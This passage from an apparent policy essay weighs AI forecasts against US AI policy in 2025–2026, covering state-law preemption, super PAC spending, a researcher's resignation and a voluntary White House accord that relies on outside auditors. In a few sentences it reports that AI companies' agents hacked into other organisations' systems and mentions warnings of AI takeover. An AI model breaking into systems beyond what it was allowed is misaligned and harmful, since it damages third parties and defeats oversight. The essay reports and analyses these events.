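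These findings are compatible with METR's, because METR measured people working with AI and Epoch measured AI working alone. A laboratory can move much faster if AI writes the code and runs the experiments while people choose what to try and notice when a result is too good to be true. The transformation forecast requires AI to take over those human tasks too. Until it does, the supply of good human judgement limits the pace, much as the last tenth of jobs limits growth in a partly automated economy.

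Epoch's test covered only one invention, and developers have since released stronger models. Owen and Bye themselves say that progress has been exceptionally fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find the same for publicly available models and add that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. A failure in October 2026 is therefore good evidence of what models could do at the time, but not very good evidence of what they will be able to do in 2028.

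Many forecasters brought their dates forward after METR's assessment. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project now expects much faster progress than it did, and that the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is less likely than not, and worries that some people are overreacting. Because these forecasts respond to the same largely redacted document, they are not independent and add little to the evidence METR had already provided.

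### Effects on the economy

The third claim, that AI will rapidly change the world, has the least support so far. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming has grown by an average of just over 2 per cent a year since 1947, and the figures show nothing close to the explosive growth that Erdil and Besiroglu describe.

Output per hour is the right measure if AI lets people produce more in the same time. But it misses benefits that nobody pays for, such as a free chatbot that explains a medical letter. It can also fall at first, while employees learn the new tools and reorganise their work. And because it varies by a percentage point or more from year to year for unrelated reasons, AI might already be adding half a point and nobody could tell.

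Both forecasts predict ordinary productivity growth in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of gradual change. Someone who thinks AI will automate AI research in 2028 doesn't expect it to have changed the average restaurant or law firm by 2026. Even Erdil did not expect American growth to pass 5 per cent for another 30 years or more. Ordinary productivity growth in 2026 would therefore refute only the claim that AI has already transformed the economy.

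Several years of productivity growth at 5 per cent would favour the forecast that AI will transform civilisation, since the best long period on record, from 1947 to 1973, averaged a little under 3 per cent. But developers would have built and released the systems responsible by then, so lawmakers who wait for economic proof of transformation will get it too late to decide whether those systems should be tested before release.

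## The split in United States policy, 2025–2026

Donald Trump's second administration has had to set AI policy without economic proof of whether AI will transform civilisation. It has opposed most regulation since its first day, so both kinds of accelerationist have had reason to support it. But some of its decisions make sense only if AI is an ordinary product, while others assume it is much more powerful.

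### Clearing away the old rules

On January 20, 2025, the day he took office, Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 order, which had required developers to report training runs above 10^26 computing operations to the government and share the results of their safety tests. On January 23, Trump signed a replacement that directed officials to find and undo earlier actions that hindered American dominance in AI, and to write an action plan within 180 days.

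The reporting duty had applied to very few companies and cost them little. Someone who expected AI to transform civilisation might have kept it, since it gave officials some warning of what was coming. Vice President JD Vance clarified the administration's forecast in Paris that February, when he compared AI to the steam engine and said it would make workers more productive. He added that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

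The AI Action Plan of July 2025 was more mixed. Much of it concerned faster permits for data centres and more exports of American technology. But it also recommended that the government test frontier models for national security risks and fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems, which suggests that the government did not see AI as ordinary software.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which were powerful but not its newest, to approved customers in China. The American government would take a quarter of the proceeds. The deal is sensible trade policy if AI is an ordinary technology and Chinese customers would otherwise buy from a Chinese supplier, but it is much harder to defend if the first country to build superintelligence "wins", as Trump told the United Nations nine months later.

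### The fight over state laws

With few federal rules left to remove, accelerationists sought preemption, which means federal law or action that overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill included no federal rules to replace them, which is why Leicht calls this kind of preemption "empty" in the April 2026 essay *Failing the Future*.

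Promising ten years of inaction is safe only if AI changes society slowly. Dario Amodei objected in the New York Times that AI might change the world fundamentally within two years. An accelerationist who agreed with him could still have wanted to stop each state from writing its own rules, but would then have needed to say what the federal government should do in the meantime.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the clause so that states with AI laws would lose access to some federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with him and then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the clause, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

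The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted with the majority once he had lost. Still, seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to drop the clause. Most of its opponents wanted states to be able to protect children, artists and consumers, which doesn't require believing in superintelligence. The vote therefore split the Republican Party much more than it split the accelerationists.

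After Congress also declined to put preemption in its annual defence bill, Trump ordered the Justice Department on December 11, 2025, to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also ordered the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with listed laws. A president cannot repeal a state law, so these laws remained in force unless a court struck them down. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

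The order also asked for a legislative proposal, which the White House published in March 2026 as a national framework. The framework would bar states from regulating the development of AI or punishing developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. Congress would create no new AI regulator and leave oversight to existing agencies. Most of the rest concerned children's safety, electricity bills, copyright and free speech.

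This is close to what Andreessen Horowitz had proposed, and it assumes that AI is an ordinary technology. It would have done little about agents that break into other companies' computers during a test. Leicht thinks the framework corrected some earlier mistakes but mainly set out which concessions accelerationists could tolerate, with little about what they wanted to achieve. He called the domestic record up to April 2026 a draw, with "no moratorium, but no substantive regulation either".

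The administration was much more willing to interfere with Anthropic. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company drop its contract limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply chain risk. A government that saw AI as an ordinary product could simply have bought from a competitor. Anyone who opposes AI regulation because they fear central control, as Guillaume Verdon does, should find this episode more alarming than a requirement to publish test results.

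### Money in the 2026 elections

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched the super PAC Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future had raised about $125 million by the end of the year. Brockman and his wife Anna also gave $25 million that year to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

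The model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In 2024 it spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who had been hostile to the industry, and he lost. Other politicians saw that they could lose their seats for opposing the industry. A super PAC that can frighten Congress does not need to win many races, because most members will avoid the subject.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. The group's allies attacked him largely for his past work at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities. Joe Lonsdale, one of the group's donors, co-founded Palantir. Campaigns choose the attacks they expect to do the most damage, so this one suggests that the group did not expect Democratic voters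 to punish a candidate for regulating AI.

Leicht thought Bores was a poor target. Many people in the industry could accept his proposals, the attacks made him better known, and supporters of regulation sent him money. Anthropic had already given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. Leicht accepted that Bores might well lose, but his argument didn't depend on the result, because Fairshake's method works only if everyone agrees that the money decided the race, and here there would always be another explanation. A moderate politician might conclude that a fight with Leading the Future was an easy way to attract publicity and donations.

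### September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (quoted in paddo, *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026), and he said both were racing towards superintelligence that improves itself. Within two days his posts had reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

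Departing employees had given such warnings before, but this time the company's own staff agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. paddo points out that the essay was still a plan to keep building. Sam Altman and Elon Musk also endorsed finding ways to pace frontier development.

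OpenAI now had leaders on both sides of the dispute. Altman, its chief executive, supported pacing, while Brockman, its president, was a major donor to Leading the Future. They may not disagree as much as this suggests, because someone can want the leading companies to slow down together and still oppose state laws. But a politician who took Leading the Future's money to oppose "doomers" would have had difficulty classifying Altman as an ally or an opponent.

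Trump answered on September 14 with a series of posts on Truth Social, his social network. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and grouped them with climate change and the investigation of his links to Russia. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their companies.

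According to the capture theory, the rules would hurt the companies' rivals more. David Sacks gave a broader explanation, describing a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. On his podcast, he and his co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) connected with the coming election and the threat that open models posed to the leading companies.

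This theory has some surface appeal because the midterm elections were eight weeks away. But Amodei had voiced similar fears in 2017, before Anthropic existed, and it would be odd for a company to arrange an admission like Hubinger's that it had no plan. OpenAI and Anthropic had also recently disclosed that their agents had hacked into other organisations' systems, which gave the public a simpler reason to worry. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17 to 20, reported by The Straits Times, 73 per cent of respondents were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent said that slowing AI development would be good.

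### Who was behind the backlash

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies, directed the charge of coordination back at the critics of AI safety. In the weeks after Coxon's resignation, he used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, and identified dozens of accounts that were attacking safety advocates. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) sorts the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR and claiming that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary.

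All nine had been around for a long time, and each became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had links to the industry or the government, including Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the White House, Sacks's podcast, and Alliance for the Future, a group that opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors. The White House also reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

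The analysis is good evidence that people with a stake in the outcome helped to spread these attacks, but weak evidence that anyone coordinated them. Coxon's posts eventually had more than 170 million views, so hostile replies would probably have risen suddenly even if every critic had acted alone. Showing coordination would require other evidence, such as shared drafts, payments, or the same unusual wording from unconnected accounts.

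Johnston searched for attacks on safety advocates and then looked at who had made them. He did not run the same search for posts that supported Coxon, so he cannot say whether industry accounts were more active on one side than safety groups were on the other. He also covered only one social network. He found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who dismiss fears about AI as marketing.

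Accelerationists reply, correctly, that safety groups have plenty of money of their own, and Johnston concedes that many are well funded. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin in 2021, several times what Leading the Future raised in its first year. Johnston claims only that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign fits the accusers as well as it fits their targets, which is more modest than his title suggests. If so, neither side can refute the other by pointing to its funding, because rich donors can fund true claims too.

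### The accord

On September 29, two weeks after the "hoax" posts, Trump invited the heads of the leading AI companies to lunch. That morning he had promised never to "stifle the growth" of a technology that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution". In the afternoon he announced that he and the companies had signed a safety agreement. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signatories as Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

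The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence sets out four layers of control and auditing. Companies promise robust internal controls and an independent external auditor to check whether those controls work. A committee of each company's board is to review what the internal and external auditors find. The companies also promise to work to stop their AI from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways". They face no penalty for breaking these promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

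Its signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Outside critics said self-policing was not enough. Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

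The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes an order Trump gave on the same day for the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". He had also just launched America.gov, a chatbot that helps people use government services and may soon let them apply for a first passport. By most definitions the chatbot is an ordinary product, but officials now have to call it super intelligence, so they no longer have a separate word to distinguish it from the systems Coxon was worried about.

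The accord has auditors check whether a company's AI is breaking into other people's computers, which is necessary only if the AI might do so without being told to. Trump had called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, but he signed a safeguard against a milder version of the same problem. The method still suits the ordinary-technology forecast, because it relies on companies to correct their own mistakes before the harm becomes serious.

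In early October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to oversee AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). One of its vice chairs, Scott Kupor, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz for many years. Another, Andrew Ferguson, led the Federal Trade Commission when it withdrew its order against Rytr.

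The accord had no dates until December 3, when the force met the six companies and the White House published a timetable. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that all of this remains voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

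The timetable goes further than anything the administration had asked for before. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as wanting controls that "monitor the alignment of models", wording that would fit a safety advocate's proposal. The pledges may also have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers with false promises.

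But each company picks and pays its own auditor. Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts, was earning about $52 million a year from Enron at the time. Some of the signatories were already doing part of what they promised. California's SB 53 is less strict in some respects, since it doesn't require an outside auditor, but a company that breaks it can be fined. The administration's framework would override such laws.

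### Whether opposing every rule works

Leicht had predicted some of this trouble in April. He writes as someone who wants accelerationists to remain influential, and argues that by opposing every rule they defeat their own aims. He thinks comprehensive regulation will come eventually, and that people who have spent years denying the need for it will have no part in writing it. Meanwhile, he argues, the least careful companies will cause harm that turns voters against the whole industry. He estimates that abilities become widely available about nine months after the leading models first have them. He expects that by the 2028 presidential primaries, populists in both parties will be running against AI, and moderates will have no record on AI risk to defend.

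He recommends that accelerationists use the period after the midterms to pass a substantive law that includes help for workers and some third-party oversight. He also recommends that they spend their money on supporting moderates and much less of it on punishing people like Bores. He is somewhat encouraged by an OpenAI policy document from that spring, which proposed a few guardrails and a large effort to make society more resilient, but he suspects it might be for show. He admits that he doesn't know what a moderate should say when a rival in a debate calls for a pause.

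Accelerationists' best reply to Leicht is that delay has worked. Opponents of California's SB 1047 got a veto in 2024, and the law that replaced it a year later was narrower. If they had followed Leicht's advice and negotiated over the first bill, they might have ended up with stricter rules. Accelerationists can add that concessions rarely end a dispute, because a new oversight body will have staff and a budget and will look for more to do.

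The strength of this reply depends on how quickly AI is expected to change society. If an accelerationist expects AI to transform civilisation by 2028, blocking binding federal rules until then protects nearly all of the period they care about, and voters' anger afterwards hardly matters. If AI will spread over several decades, two years without such rules matter little compared with the rules that follow, which may last for a generation. Leicht's argument is therefore strongest for the accelerationists who think AI is an ordinary technology, and they have been among the most determined to oppose special rules for it.

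The events of September support him in part. He had doubted that politicians would turn to the White House's framework after a major incident, and when incidents came, the White House turned to outside auditors, a form of the third-party oversight he had recommended. Accelerationists kept this oversight voluntary, which is more than he might have expected, but they lost public support. On November 3 voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Many of those voters were thinking of electricity bills and water, and probably few had a view on superintelligence. But developers need data centres to train and run their models, so a county that refuses one may slow AI more than a law that requires a safety report.
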